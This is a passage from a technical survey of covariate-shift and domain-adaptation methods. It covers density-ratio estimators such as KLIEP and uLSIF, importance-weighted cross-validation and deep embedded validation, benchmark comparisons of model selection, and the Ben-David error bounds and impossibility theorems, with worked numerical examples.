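and the user can estimate both averages from the samples. In terms of the coefficients, the objective is ½ aᵀGa − gᵀa, where the matrix G holds the source averages of the products φ_l(x)·φ_k(x) and the vector g holds the target averages of the φ_l(x). LSIF adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients and requires them all to be non-negative.

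The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops that requirement and uses a quadratic penalty of strength γ. The solution is then a formula,

a = (G + γI)⁻¹ g,

where I is the identity matrix, and the user replaces any negative coefficients with zero afterwards. Another formula gives the leave-one-out cross-validation score, for which the method would otherwise have to be refitted once for every held-out pair of inputs. A single matrix inversion is enough for all of them. With tuning included, uLSIF was about five to ten times faster than the logistic classifier in the experiments of Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection* (2008).

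All of these methods give the same weights in the two-group example if they can assign one weight to each group and use no penalty. With 900 source inputs from A, 100 from B and 250 target inputs from each, the weights are 0.556 for A and 5 for B. For the classifier, 250 of the 350 inputs from B are target inputs, so the odds are 2.5, and multiplying by the ratio of source to target inputs, 1000/500, gives 5. The methods differ when hardly any two inputs are alike, because each then relies on an assumption about how the weight varies between inputs. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori later placed the existing estimators in a single framework based on Bregman divergences, a family of measures of mismatch that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

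### A benchmark comparison

The 2008 paper also compares the methods on nine public datasets, five for regression and four for classification, with 7 to 21 input variables. In each trial, the experimenters picked one variable, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and accepted examples into the target sample with probability min(1, 4v²), where v is the rescaled value. This made low values rare in the target sample. The experimenters drew 100 labelled source examples uniformly from the rest and used 500 unlabelled target inputs.

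The predictor was a sum of 50 Gaussian bumps fitted by weighted least squares. Sugiyama and colleagues explain in their longer 2008 paper on KLIEP, which uses the same design, that they deliberately used few bumps so that the model would be misspecified. The table gives the target error relative to unweighted training, averaged over 100 trials per dataset.

| Method | Average over nine datasets | Best dataset | Worst dataset | Computing time (uLSIF = 1) |
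|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Two densities, divided | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.17 | 0.87 | 1.84 | 3.50 |
| Logistic classifier | 1.07 | 0.91 | 1.38 | 3.27 |
| KLIEP | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 3.64 |
| uLSIF | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

With 100 labelled examples and a moderate shift, three of the five methods did worse on average than ignoring the shift, and bad weights could nearly double the error. The other two methods reduced the error by only 4% or 5%, while the error's standard deviation from trial to trial was about 35%.

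The ranking deserves some caution because the inventors of KLIEP and uLSIF ran the comparison. Kernel mean matching used the median-distance rule to set its kernel width. When Sugiyama and colleagues tried other widths in the same design, the method's average error ranged from 0.98 to 1.20 across the three settings they reported, so the choice of width explains much of its poor performance.

Que and Belkin found a different order in *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem* (2013), which compared several estimators with their own method of treating the ratio as the solution of an integral equation. On a regression dataset about computer activity, with 100 labelled examples, the normalized error was 0.74 without weights, 1.86 with kernel mean matching and 0.39 with LSIF. Dividing two density estimates, with a floor under the denominator, was as good as LSIF, at 0.36 to 0.38, and their own method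 reached 0.32 to 0.33. They also tested handwritten digits, with a target that contained only 0, 1, 5 and 6. With 500 labelled examples, kernel mean matching came first, cutting the error rate from 12.9% to 10.3%, while LSIF cut it only to 12.2%. No estimator was best throughout, so a built-in way to check the settings on the data at hand is more valuable than a high rank in any one comparison.

### The relative ratio

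Large weights are hard to estimate and make the weighted loss noisy, an effect measured in a later section. Shimodaira flattened the weights by raising them to a power, which reduces the noise. But *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that raising an estimated weight to a power does not necessarily give a good estimate of the true weight raised to that power.

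The relative weight, mentioned earlier as another way to limit the weights, allows the user to estimate a tamer quantity from the start. It divides the target density by a mixture of the two densities:

w_β(x) = p_T(x) / (β·p_T(x) + (1 − β)·p_S(x)), with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 1/2, the upper limit of 1/β is 2. An ordinary weight of 8 becomes 1.78, and one of 200,000 becomes just under 2. The least-squares method still works: the user minimizes half the mixture average of ŵ_β(x)², minus the target average of ŵ_β(x), and again gets a closed-form solution. However, training with relative weights no longer corresponds exactly to training on the target distribution. As β rises from 0 to 1, the training moves from full importance weighting to none.

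Lu and colleagues also describe a way to fit the weights and the predictor together, based on a bound that shows how errors in the weights affect the result. If no loss exceeds M, then for any weight function ŵ

½ R_T(h)² ≤ (source average of ŵ(x)·ℓ(h(x), y))² + M² · source average of (ŵ(x) − w(x))².

The usual two-step procedure minimizes the last term first and then the weighted loss. The joint method minimizes the whole right-hand side at once, which can make the weights slightly less accurate but lower the weighted loss. In a one-dimensional regression with 150 source examples and 150 target inputs, the mean squared error was 0.145 without weights, 0.020 with flattened uLSIF weights, 0.016 with relative weights and 0.013 with the joint method. Noise alone contributes 0.010 to each of these errors.

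### What each method assumes about the ratio

None of these methods can make up for a lack of overlap between source and target. In the earlier example where the source lacks group C, kernel mean matching on group membership gives A and B the same weights as if C did not exist, if the weights must average exactly 1. A classifier can at least reveal the problem, because it will assign target inputs from C a probability close to 1 of coming from the target.

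Most of the methods also assume or impose an upper limit on the ratio. Kernel mean matching caps it at B, which Huang and colleagues set to 1,000. The convergence proofs for KLIEP require the ratio to lie between two positive constants, which rules out even cases where the source covers a region that the target does not. LSIF and uLSIF fit a finite sum of Gaussian bumps, which is always bounded. Their convergence theorems compare the estimate with the best ratio that the chosen bumps can express under the penalty used in fitting, not with the true ratio.

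The classifier can produce weights of any size, but the theory behind it typically assumes that the ratio has a known parametric form, which is not guaranteed for real data. The assumption does hold in the test with shifted normal distributions. The logarithm of the weight there is x₁ − 1/2, so a logistic regression that is linear in the inputs can match the weight exactly, even though the weight has no upper limit.

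These methods all assume that similar inputs have similar weights, or that the ratio has some other simple shape. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a later section gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed when the ratio is unknown and may take any shape.

### Estimating a ratio without an upper limit (2026)

Unbounded ratios arise easily. For example, if the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x on the same interval, then w(x) = −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. The weight exceeds 5 for only 0.7% of source inputs, but for 4% of target inputs.

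*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* handles such cases in three steps, using N unlabelled inputs from each distribution:

1. Estimate the relative weight w_β with a kernel method. This is feasible because w_β is bounded.
2. Truncate the estimate, setting negative values to 0 and cutting off anything above D/(βD + 1 − β), the relative weight that corresponds to an ordinary weight of D.
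3. Convert the result back with ŵ = (1 − β)·ŵ_β / (1 − β·ŵ_β), which gives weights between 0 and D.

The conversion is another form of the classifier formula, since β·w_β(x) is the probability that an input drawn from the mixture came from the target. It is just as sensitive near the limit. With β = 1/2, a relative weight of 1.90 converts to 19 and one of 1.98 to 99. Truncation keeps the estimate away from this limit, where a small error would produce a very large weight. The cap D rises with N, so that the truncation eventually removes nothing important.

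The guarantee has two conditions. The relative weight must be smooth, to a degree s of at least 1/2, and the source average of w^k must be finite for some k above 2. With high probability, the error of the relative weight is then of order N^(−s/(2s+1)), the best possible rate. The error of the converted weight is of order

N^(−(1 − 4/k)·s/(2s+1)).

If every power of w has a finite average, as in the −log x example, k can be arbitrarily large and the conversion loses almost nothing. With k at 4 or below, the exponent is zero or positive and the bound does not shrink, although the theorem formally allows such cases. The prescribed cap, D = N^(2s/(k(2s+1))), is also very low at realistic sample sizes. With s = 1, k = 8 and a million inputs from each distribution, D is about 3.2, which would cut off the weight of 5 in the two-group example. The theorem describes how the error shrinks in the long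 run and is a poor guide to setting the cap for a given dataset.

The paper then uses the estimated weights in kernel regression with n labelled source examples. If every power of w has a finite average, the regression converges at almost the rate it would reach with known weights, provided that N is at least n^(1 + 1/(2s)). For 1,000 labelled examples, this means about 32,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution when s = 1, and a million when s = 1/2. These figures show only how the requirement scales, because the theorem also involves unspecified constants. With fewer unlabelled inputs, the near-optimal rate holds only for a limited range of smoothness in the regression function. Collecting enough inputs may be easier for text or images from the web than for patient records.

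The regression theorem assumes that the kernel space contains the true function. Gogolashvili and colleagues showed that, in that case, weights do not change which function the fit approaches. The paper leaves open the case of misspecified models, which need the weights most.

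## Importance-weighted cross-validation (2007)

A user with good weights must still make choices such as the flattening exponent, the strength of a complexity penalty, and whether to fit a line or a parabola. The usual tool is cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the labelled data and measures the error on the rest. Under covariate shift, all the labelled data come from the source, so cross-validation estimates source error and would favour classifier 1 in the two-group example.

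In their 2007 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues proposed multiplying each held-out loss by its importance weight. They called the result importance-weighted cross-validation, or IWCV.

### The formulas and the proof

Split the n source examples at random into k parts D_1, …, D_k, and let h_j be the predictor that the training method produces from all the parts except D_j. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation computes

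(1/k) Σ_j (1/|D_j|) Σ ℓ(h_j(x), y),

where the inner sum runs over the examples (x, y) in D_j. IWCV computes

(1/k) Σ_j (1/|D_j|) Σ w(x) ℓ(h_j(x), y).

If k = n, every part holds a single example, which gives the leave-one-out version:

(1/n) Σ_j w(x_j) ℓ(h_j(x_j), y_j).

The user computes the score for each candidate and picks the one with the lowest. The score weights each held-out loss by the full w(x), even for candidates trained with flattened weights, because it has to estimate target risk.

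Let R(n) be the average target risk of the predictors the method learns from random source samples of size n. The following steps prove that the leave-one-out score has expected value R(n − 1).

Take one term, j, and hold the other n − 1 examples fixed. This also fixes h_j, since the method never saw example j, and (x_j, y_j) is a fresh draw from S. By the weighting identity, the term's expected value is

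source average of w(x) · ℓ(h_j(x), y) = R_T(h_j).

By definition, the average of R_T(h_j) over all samples of the other n − 1 examples is R(n − 1). Each of the n terms therefore has expected value R(n − 1), and so does their mean. The terms are not independent, since any two predictors share n − 2 training examples, but this does not change the expected value of their mean.

The argument holds for any loss, model or training method, including the 0/1 loss, neural networks and nonparametric methods, whereas Shimodaira's criterion requires a differentiable likelihood. It also applies when the data are split into k equal parts, but the score then estimates the risk of training on a smaller set, such as 135 examples when 150 are split into ten parts.

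The proof assumes that the weights are known and finite at the training inputs. This is not quite enough, because the weighting identity also requires the source and target to overlap. When the source lacks group C, every training input has a finite weight, but the score does not include the error on C.

### The experiments of 2007

The first simulation fits a straight line to the curve sin(πx)/(πx). The source inputs are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Each of 1,000 runs draws 150 source examples and uses ten-fold cross-validation to choose the flattening exponent α from 0, 0.1, …, 1. The second simulation is a two-class problem with two input variables and 500 source examples.

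Sugiyama and colleagues ran a practical test on 14 data sets from five people operating a brain-computer interface. Electrodes on the scalp record brain activity, and a linear classifier infers which of two movements the person intends. The signals drift between sessions, so a classifier trained in one session may do worse in the next. The table compares the ways of choosing α, with figures for the recordings averaged over the 14 data sets.

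| | Ordinary cross-validation | IWCV | Best α, chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression simulation (squared error) | 0.356 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| Classification simulation (error rate) | 13.2% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| Brain-computer recordings (error rate) | 19.1% | 18.9% | 18.2% |

IWCV removes nearly all of the avoidable error in the regression simulation and a little over half in the classification simulation. Both differences from ordinary cross-validation are statistically significant. However, the conditions are favourable because the simulations use the same labelling rule for source and target, and the weights are known exactly. In the regression problem, the weights also never exceed about 29. Sugiyama and colleagues found only slightly larger errors when they repeated both simulations with estimated densities, but densities are easy to estimate with one or two variables and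 simple distributions.

The recordings are weaker evidence. IWCV had a lower error than the unweighted classifier on five data sets, a higher error on one, and the same error on eight. Three of the five improvements came from the same person. IWCV had a lower error than ordinary cross-validation on three data sets and never had a higher one, but the differences were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Those three test sets had 112 trials each, so the differences amount to one or two trials. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all three untied comparisons one time in four. The paper gives no significance test for the recordings.

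It is also uncertain whether the drift was covariate shift, since the relation between brain signals and intentions may change from day to day. Sugiyama and colleagues noted that, within each person's data, IWCV tended to help more when the estimated gap between the input distributions was larger. But the person with the largest gaps gained nothing from IWCV in any of three sessions.

### Unbiased, but noisy and lopsided

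Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledged that an unbiased score need not select well, because it also has variance. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, give the variance for a fixed predictor h and n held-out source examples:

(1/n) · (target average of w(x)·ℓ(h(x), y)² − R_T(h)²).

With n labelled target examples, the formula would be the same but without w(x). Large weights are therefore most harmful where target inputs are common and losses are high.

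In the three-point example, suppose the user chooses between the unweighted line and the fully weighted one, each at its large-sample position. The weighted line is better on the target by 0.34. On 100 held-out source examples, the difference between the two lines' weighted scores has a standard deviation of 0.68, so the user would pick the worse line about 30% of the time. With 1,000 source examples, this falls to about 5%. With only 100 labelled target examples, it would be about 7%.

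The estimate's errors can also be lopsided. If group C again makes up only a millionth of the source, and classifier 1 gets all of C wrong, its target error is 38%. Nearly all source samples of 1,000 people miss C and give an estimate near 18%, while the rare sample that includes someone from C gives an estimate above 20,000%. These average out to 38%, so the estimate is unbiased even though it is practically never close to the truth.

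Kouw and Loog measured a milder version of this skew by drawing 10,000 data sets at each of several sizes. The target was a standard normal distribution and the source was narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.75. With two validation examples, about two thirds of the data sets gave too low an estimate of the risk, and the regularization parameter chosen from them was typically too high. The skew had almost disappeared by 32 examples, so in one dimension with a moderate shift, the problem is confined to very small samples. Kouw and Loog expect more variables to require more data. When the source is wider than the target, the skew reverses.

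*On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) points out that estimated weights add their own noise. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from the same year in which various weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

### A correction for the variance

Some of the noise is removable because the weights have a known average. Over the source, w(x) averages exactly 1. If the weights in a particular sample average more than 1, the sample has too many heavily weighted inputs, and the weighted loss is probably too high as well. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) used this fact to correct the score, a technique known as a control variate, and found that it led to better choices of settings. The corrected estimate is

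average of w·ℓ + η · (average of w − 1), with η = −Cov(w·ℓ, w)/Var(w).

In the earlier two-group sample of 1,000, 120 people came from B instead of the expected 100. If classifier 1 errs at its usual rates, the weighted error is 26.4%, while the true target error is 22.5%. The weights average 1.089 and η is −0.444, so the correction subtracts 3.9 points and gives 22.5%. It is exact here because only the group sizes differ from their expected values. It does not correct for chance variation in how many members of B the classifier gets wrong. Across random samples of 1,000, the correction reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 3.1 points to 2.5.

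You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combined this correction with a change in where the weights come from. Their method, deep embedded validation (DEV), is for neural networks trained on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. Many such networks learn internal features, the numbers computed from an input before the final prediction, whose distribution is similar in source and target. Raw images from two sources may hardly overlap, but the features may overlap well, which keeps the weights moderate. DEV works as follows:

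1. Set aside part of the labelled source data and train each candidate network on the rest, together with the target inputs.
2. Compute the candidate's features for its source training inputs and for the target inputs.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the two sets of features apart, and convert its probabilities into weights.
4. Apply these weights to the losses on the held-out source data, correct the average with the control variate, and choose the candidate with the lowest result.

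Kaichao You and colleagues tested DEV on three image collections, using a different adaptation method for each. The candidate models differed in learning rate and one or two other settings. For IWCV, they computed the weights from the features of a standard pretrained network. The table gives the selected models' accuracy on the target data, in per cent.

| Selection by | VisDA (rendered to real images) | Office-31 (office objects) | Digits |
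|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 66.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| IWCV | 54.7 | 83.7 | – |
| DEV | 72.4 | 87.8 | 94.2 |
| Target labels | 72.6 | 88.2 | 94.5 |

On all three, DEV came within half a point of selection with target labels. On VisDA, IWCV did far worse than using no weights. Most of DEV's advantage there came from the new weights, since it reached 70.2% without the control variate.

Kaichao You and colleagues describe DEV as unbiased, but this holds only if the relationship between features and labels is the same in source and target. Covariate shift in the original inputs does not guarantee that, because a network can discard details that determine the label. Suppose a network gives target photographs of cats the same features as source photographs of dogs. The weights will all be close to 1 and the score will be close to the source error, which may be low even though the network labels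 every target cat a dog.

The control variate can also be unreliable when badly estimated weights all lie far from 1. The corrected estimate is the height, at weight 1, of the straight line that best fits the weighted losses as a function of the weights. With no weights near 1, the line has to be extended beyond the data, and a model's estimated risk can even be negative. A user who picks the model with the lowest estimated risk would then choose that model.

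### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Later, broader tests did not confirm DEV's early results. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared selection scores for 20 adaptation methods on simulated data, images, text, tables and brain signals. The correlation between score and target accuracy was 0.98 for a score that used target labels, 0.56 for importance weighting and at most 0.06 for DEV. DEV was designed for deep networks, however, and these 20 methods are not deep. Among scores that did not use target labels, circular validation had the highest correlation, at 0.71. It adapts a model from source to target, labels the target inputs with the model's predictions, adapts back from target to source, and checks the result against the true source labels.

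These correlations pool many data sets, so they partly reflect that some data sets are easier than others. A user with one data set needs the score to rank candidates on that data set, which is harder. Lalou and colleagues found that when the importance-weighted score was close to 1, target accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Some adaptation methods lost up to 10% accuracy when their settings were chosen without target labels.

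A more direct measure is the accuracy a user loses by trusting a score. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports this loss for 12 shifts between photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. Each shift had 200 candidates, from ten adaptation methods each saved at 20 points in training. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with the best candidate.

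| Selection by | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source data | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| DEV | 17.5 | 49.3 |
| Most confident predictions on target inputs | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Agreement with the candidates' combined predictions | 2.0 | 4.5 |

DEV did worse than plain source validation on 11 of the 12 shifts. The contrast with the 2019 results is probably due in part to the number and variety of candidate models. When a user compares more models using noisy scores, the lowest score is more likely to belong to a bad model whose estimate is low by chance.

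Source validation still isn't safe. It lost 9.8 points on a set of wildlife-camera images, where agreement lost 0.9. On a set of medical images, source validation lost 4.3 points and agreement lost 13.1. Agreement among candidates is informative only if they don't make the same mistakes, and no theorem like the one for IWCV supports using agreement to choose among them.

Recent applications have nonetheless used scores of this kind. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) chose its settings by agreement and by a measure of how confident and varied the predictions are. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) also selected models without labels, and noted that all the methods it compared against had reported the accuracy of models chosen with target labels. Accuracies reported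 this way are higher than a user without target labels should expect.

A few target labels help a lot in choosing a model. On the same 12 shifts, Kay and colleagues found that labelling 50 randomly chosen target examples reduced the average loss to 2.0 points, the same as the agreement score, and labelling 100 reduced it to 1.3. Their own method mainly labels the examples that best separate the leading candidates. Across 26 tasks, it usually needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best, but on one language task it was still 56 points short of the best after 100 labels.

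### When the data cannot reveal which model transfers

Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) prove in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* that it is impossible in general to learn from the samples which class of models carries over best to the target, even with plenty of source data and a few target labels.

They consider nested hypothesis classes, H_1 inside H_2 and so on, with n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples. Each class has a transfer exponent ρ, which describes how much a good result on the source says about the target. Measure a predictor's excess error on both distributions relative to the best source predictor in the class. Then, up to a constant,

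excess target error ≤ (excess source error)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1, a predictor's excess error on the target shrinks at the same rate as its excess error on the source. With ρ = 2, a predictor within 0.0001 of the best on the source may still be 0.01 worse than the best on the target. The exponent can differ from one class of predictors to another, and a larger class may transfer better or worse than a smaller one.

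Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that needs no knowledge of the exponents. Up to logarithmic factors, it does as well as the guarantee for the smallest class that contains the best source predictor, or as well as learning from the target examples alone, whichever is better. Another class may have a much better guarantee. Someone who knew which class it was could achieve that guarantee, but no algorithm can always do so without that knowledge.

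The proof uses two classes of VC dimension 1. H_1 contains two threshold rules that disagree only on one narrow strip of inputs. H_2 adds two intervals that disagree only on another strip. Each strip has a source probability of 1/(32n_S), so most source samples miss both. One strip has a much higher target probability than the other, and the learner can't tell which. A learner that knew would pick a predictor from the class whose members disagree only on the strip that is less probable under the target, where a mistake adds little to the target error.

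Suppose the two exponents are 1 and 2, and there are a million source examples. Ignoring constants, the informed learner has an excess target error of one in a million. Any other learner has, in some version of the problem, at least a one in eight chance of an excess error of order one in a thousand. This remains true with up to 176 labelled target examples.

The construction also changes some labels outside the strips, so it is not a case of covariate shift. The learner receives no unlabelled target inputs beyond the labelled sample. Importance weights would resolve the difficulty, because the learner could use them to tell which strip is more probable under the target distribution. Enough unlabelled data would also resolve it, since 50,000 target inputs would include about nine from the more probable strip and almost certainly none from the less probable one.

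## Error bounds and the first impossibility theorems (2006 to 2010)

Importance weighting adjusts the training data to suit the target. Other work leaves training unchanged and bounds the target error of a predictor trained on the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved such a bound for classification in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), then corrected and extended it in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Their bound allows the labelling rule to change, so it does not assume covariate shift, but it does require that some hypothesis in H do well on both distributions.

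### The bound and its proof

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and the loss counts errors. The bound uses two quantities that link the source to the target. The H-delta-H distance, written dist(S, T) here, is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of a region where two hypotheses in H disagree. (Some papers, including these two, multiply it by two.) The joint error, λ_H, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single hypothesis in H attains. Call that hypothesis h*. Then every h in H satisfies

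R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + dist(S, T) + λ_H.

The proof has three steps. P_S and P_T stand for probabilities under the source and the target.

1. Wherever h makes an error on a target input, either h* makes the same error or the two disagree. Hence R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h and h* disagree).
2. The distance covers every region where two hypotheses disagree, including this one. Hence P_T(h and h* disagree) ≤ P_S(h and h* disagree) + dist(S, T).
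3. Wherever h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong. Hence P_S(h and h* disagree) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Together, the steps give a bound equal to R_S(h) plus the distance plus λ_H, where λ_H is the sum of the two errors of h*. The 2006 theorem measured the distance over the regions that single hypotheses label 1, but step 2 requires the regions where two hypotheses disagree. The 2010 version corrected this.

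If the distance is measured over all possible regions, the bound does not need the joint error under covariate shift, because the target error exceeds the source error by at most the largest difference in probability over any region. But no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate that difference for arbitrary distributions, and it is often close to its maximum of 1 when adaptation is easy.

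In the earlier example with two groups, classifier 1 has a source error of 8.5% and a target error of 22.5%, and classifier 2 has 12% on both. If H contains only these two, the joint error is 24%, from classifier 2. If the two classifiers never err on the same person, they disagree on 20.5% of the source and 34.5% of the target, so the distance is 14%. The bound is then 46.5% for classifier 1 and 50% for classifier 2. Both figures are valid but loose, and they rank the classifiers in the wrong order. The distance and the joint error are the same for every h in H, so the hypothesis with the lowest bound is always the one with the lowest source error. The bound therefore limits the target error of plain ERM but gives no basis for choosing a different hypothesis from the same class.

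### What the user can estimate without target labels

Labelled source data give an estimate of R_S(h). If H has a finite VC dimension, the distance can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. The user trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, much as in the classifier method for estimating weights, but uses only its error rate. With equal numbers of inputs from each side, the distance is 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error rate of any classifier that marks one of the disagreement regions as "target" and the rest as "source", or the reverse. The distance is 0 if no such classifier beats chance and 1 if one separates the two samples perfectly.

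Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable even for linear rules, so in practice people use a good one instead. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues did this in 2006 for a program that tags words with their parts of speech. They trained it on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three sets of features. The distances below are halved to match the definition used here.

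| Features | Training loss | Approximate distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words and contexts | 0.003 | 0.90 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.254 | 0.11 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.11 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes words by how often they occur together with certain words that are common in both kinds of text. It had the lowest target error, with a small training loss and a small distance. The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it also destroyed the information needed for tagging. These results suggested choosing features that make source and target look alike, which a later section discusses, though three rows are limited evidence. The first row also shows how loose the bound can be, because a distance of 0.90 makes the bound on target error at least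 90%.

A guarantee computed from samples must also allow for sampling error. If v is the VC dimension of H and the user has m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the 2010 paper adds

4 · √((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m).

In its experiments on product reviews, the classifiers were linear with 1,600 features, so v was 1,601, and each product category had at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews. The extra term is then about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million reviews from each category. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledged that they had far too little data for a meaningful number, and used the experiments to check whether the bound had the right shape. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds for neural networks on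 image classification and found them all vacuous too. After they tightened the sampling terms, a bound based on importance weights was the tightest that a user could estimate, provided that source and target overlap.

The joint error λ_H depends on target labels, so it can't be estimated from source data and unlabelled target data alone, however much there is. The 2010 paper points out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier. For its product review experiments, the paper reasonably assumed that λ_H was negligible, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same in reviews of books and kitchen knives. Most of the bounds collected in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a similar term.

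The 2010 paper also bounds the error of a classifier trained on a weighted mixture of source and target examples, and under this bound a modest number of target labels can make the source data redundant. For example, with a VC dimension of 1,601 and a distance and joint error that total 0.715, the mixture that minimizes the bound uses no source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, giving any weight to source data makes the bound worse, even if the source data is unlimited.

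### Other losses

The H-delta-H distance is designed for counting errors, so it does not apply directly to predictions such as a price or a temperature. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced it with the discrepancy distance,

disc(S, T) = the largest value over h and h′ in H of |source average of ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) − target average of ℓ(h(x), h′(x))|.

With the 0/1 loss, this is the H-delta-H distance. With squared error, it is the largest change in the average squared gap between any two predictors when the inputs change from source to target. Its definition doesn't use labels, so unlabelled samples are again enough to estimate it for suitable classes.

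Mansour and colleagues also gave a bound that avoids counting the error of an imperfect class several times. Let h_S and h_T be the best hypotheses in H for the source and the target. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality (absolute error does, squared error does not), then

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + source average of ℓ(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + source average of ℓ(h_S, h_T).

Suppose the same hypothesis is best for both distributions and has 10% error on each. The new bound on its error is then 10% plus the distance, while the older one is 30% plus the distance. In other cases the older bound is smaller. Both bounds contain terms that depend on target labels.

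Mansour and colleagues also use the discrepancy to choose weights. They pick the weights on the source sample that minimize its discrepancy from the target sample, rather than estimating w(x). This method ignores any difference between the distributions that leaves the average disagreement between every pair of hypotheses in H unchanged.

### Twelve points on a line

The bounds left open whether a better algorithm could do without one of their terms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David and colleagues asked whether assuming covariate shift could replace the need for a small distance or a small joint error, and a small example suggests that it can't.

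Twelve numbered points lie on a line. The source distribution is uniform over the six odd-numbered points, and the target distribution is uniform over the six even-numbered ones.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S | T | S |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

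H consists of the threshold rules, which label points 1 below the cut-off and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds because each point has the same label under both distributions. Each distribution is also easy to learn on its own, since a cut-off below 0 makes no source errors and one between 10 and 11 makes no target errors.

Two thresholds disagree on the interval between their cut-offs. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the distance is exactly 1/6.

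For the joint error, suppose the cut-off lies just above the k-th even point. The rule is then right on k target points and wrong on the other 6 − k. Below the cut-off there are also k − 1 odd points, which the rule wrongly labels 1. The errors add up to 5 whatever the value of k, and each point has a probability of 1/6, so the sum is 5/6. Moving the cut-off above the next odd point adds an error, and a cut-off below all the points gives six errors. The joint error is therefore 5/6. (Ben-David and colleagues give the distance as the gap between neighbouring points on a unit interval and the joint error as 1 minus that gap, which is correct only up to constants.)

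With a cut-off below 0, the source error is 0 and the bound is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which equals the target error. With 1,000 points of each kind instead of six, the distance falls to 0.001 and the joint error rises to 0.999. The two input distributions are then nearly indistinguishable to a threshold rule, but the best source rule still fails on the target.

The joint error enters the bound only because the proof uses h* as the point of comparison, so a different proof might avoid it. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes an alternative that uses the true labelling rules instead. It replaces the joint error with the error that one distribution's labelling rule makes on the other, which is zero under covariate shift with fixed labels. But the argument works only if the true rules are close to H. The true rule in the twelve-point example is not, because it switches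 eleven times and a threshold can switch only once.

### Two labellings, one set of data

Algorithms that ignore the target inputs fail on the example so far. To show that all algorithms fail on it, we keep the source as it is and consider two versions of the target. The even points all have label 1 in version 1, as in the table, and label 0 in version 2.

In both versions, the learner sees odd points with label 0 and even points with no label, with the same probabilities. Suppose it outputs a predictor h, which need not be a threshold rule. At each even point, h is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its target errors in the two versions add up to 1. Whatever samples the learner gets, its error is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the versions. So in at least one version, the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The same argument covers learners that make random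 choices.

This is the proof of one of the two theorems. In the order of the 2010 paper it is Theorem 2:

**Covariate shift and a small H-delta-H distance do not guarantee a low target error.** For every ε above zero, there are a source distribution and a target input distribution, at most ε apart in this distance, on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the inputs preserves covariate shift but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

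In both versions, some threshold rule makes no target errors, so a weak hypothesis class does not explain the learner's failure. In version 2, a cut-off below 0 labels every point correctly, so the joint error is zero and plain ERM does well. In version 1, the joint error is 5/6. The bound for that cut-off is therefore 1/6 in version 2 and 1 in version 1, but the data are the same in both, so the user can't tell which bound applies.

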